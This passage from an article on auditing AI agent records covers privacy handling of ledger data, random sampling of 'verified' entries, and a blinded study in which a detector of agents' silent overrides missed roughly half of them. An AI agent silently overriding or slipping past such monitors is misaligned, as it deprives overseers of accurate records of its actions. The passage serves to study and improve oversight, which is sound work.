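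Personal data are harder to deal with. EU data-protection law continues to apply to personal data processed under the AI Act (Article 2(7), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If supplier S-208 is a self-employed person, the ledger row may contain a name and a bank account number. The correction also identifies the auditor. It would reduce the problem to save only the fields that the post-condition tests, but then the accountant wouldn't have seen the dollar sign.

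A sensible compromise is to keep amounts, currencies and codes in full, replace the bank details with a reference to the ledger, restrict access and set a date for deletion. Replacing the account number with a plain hash protects it less than it seems to, because someone with a list of possible numbers can hash each one and look for a match. Wang and colleagues consider privacy-aware auditing an open problem in research on agents.

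### Which records to open

Auditors can't open every record, but if they review only the low-rated ones, they learn nothing about errors in the rest. Suppose the runtime labels 900 of 1,000 entries "verified", 18 of which are wrong, and the other 100 "unreliable", 60 of which are wrong. An auditor who reviews all the unreliable entries finds 60 errors but misses the 18 in the verified group. Those 18 may do more damage, because the company acts on verified entries without looking at them again.

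The auditor therefore also needs a fairly large random sample of the verified entries. A sample of 100 would have about a 12% chance of containing none of the 18 errors. With 300, the chance is below 0.1%.

The detector audit by Adeniji and colleagues included such a sample. They drew 30 events that the detector had flagged as silent overrides and 30 that it hadn't, mixed them and hid the flags. One annotator could judge 23 of the flagged events and confirmed 20 (87%), but also found 10 silent overrides among the 24 unflagged events that this annotator could judge. Because unflagged events were about twice as common overall, the detector had missed roughly half of all silent overrides by this annotator's standard. A review of flagged events alone would have produced the 87% and no hint of the rest. (In 8 of the 10 missed cases, the agent had repeated the call, which the researchers' definition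 excludes. Without those, the detector found 83%.)

Hiding the labels also matters, because professional reviewers may follow them just as lay readers do. In an earlier review, one of the researchers chose 90 runs, partly by the detectors' flags, and checked them with every label visible. For 67 of the runs, the researcher accepted all the labels in a single step. On whether the agent had recovered from a fault, the researcher agreed with the detector in 19 of 19 cases. Two other annotators, who saw random runs without labels, agreed with it in 17 of 20 and 17 of 18 cases. These numbers are too small to prove that the visible labels caused the difference, and the researchers had also used the first set of runs to improve the detector.

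Auditors can also approve everything without reading it. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70–85% of the segments in a model's reasoning are right, so an auditor who does this will still look fairly accurate. They suggest planting errors of varying difficulty, because a careful auditor approves fewer segments as they get harder, while a careless one approves nearly all of them however hard they are. In the invoice example, the company could add a few invented records with the wrong currency and a "verified" label to the auditor's queue, as long as none of them reaches the ledger.
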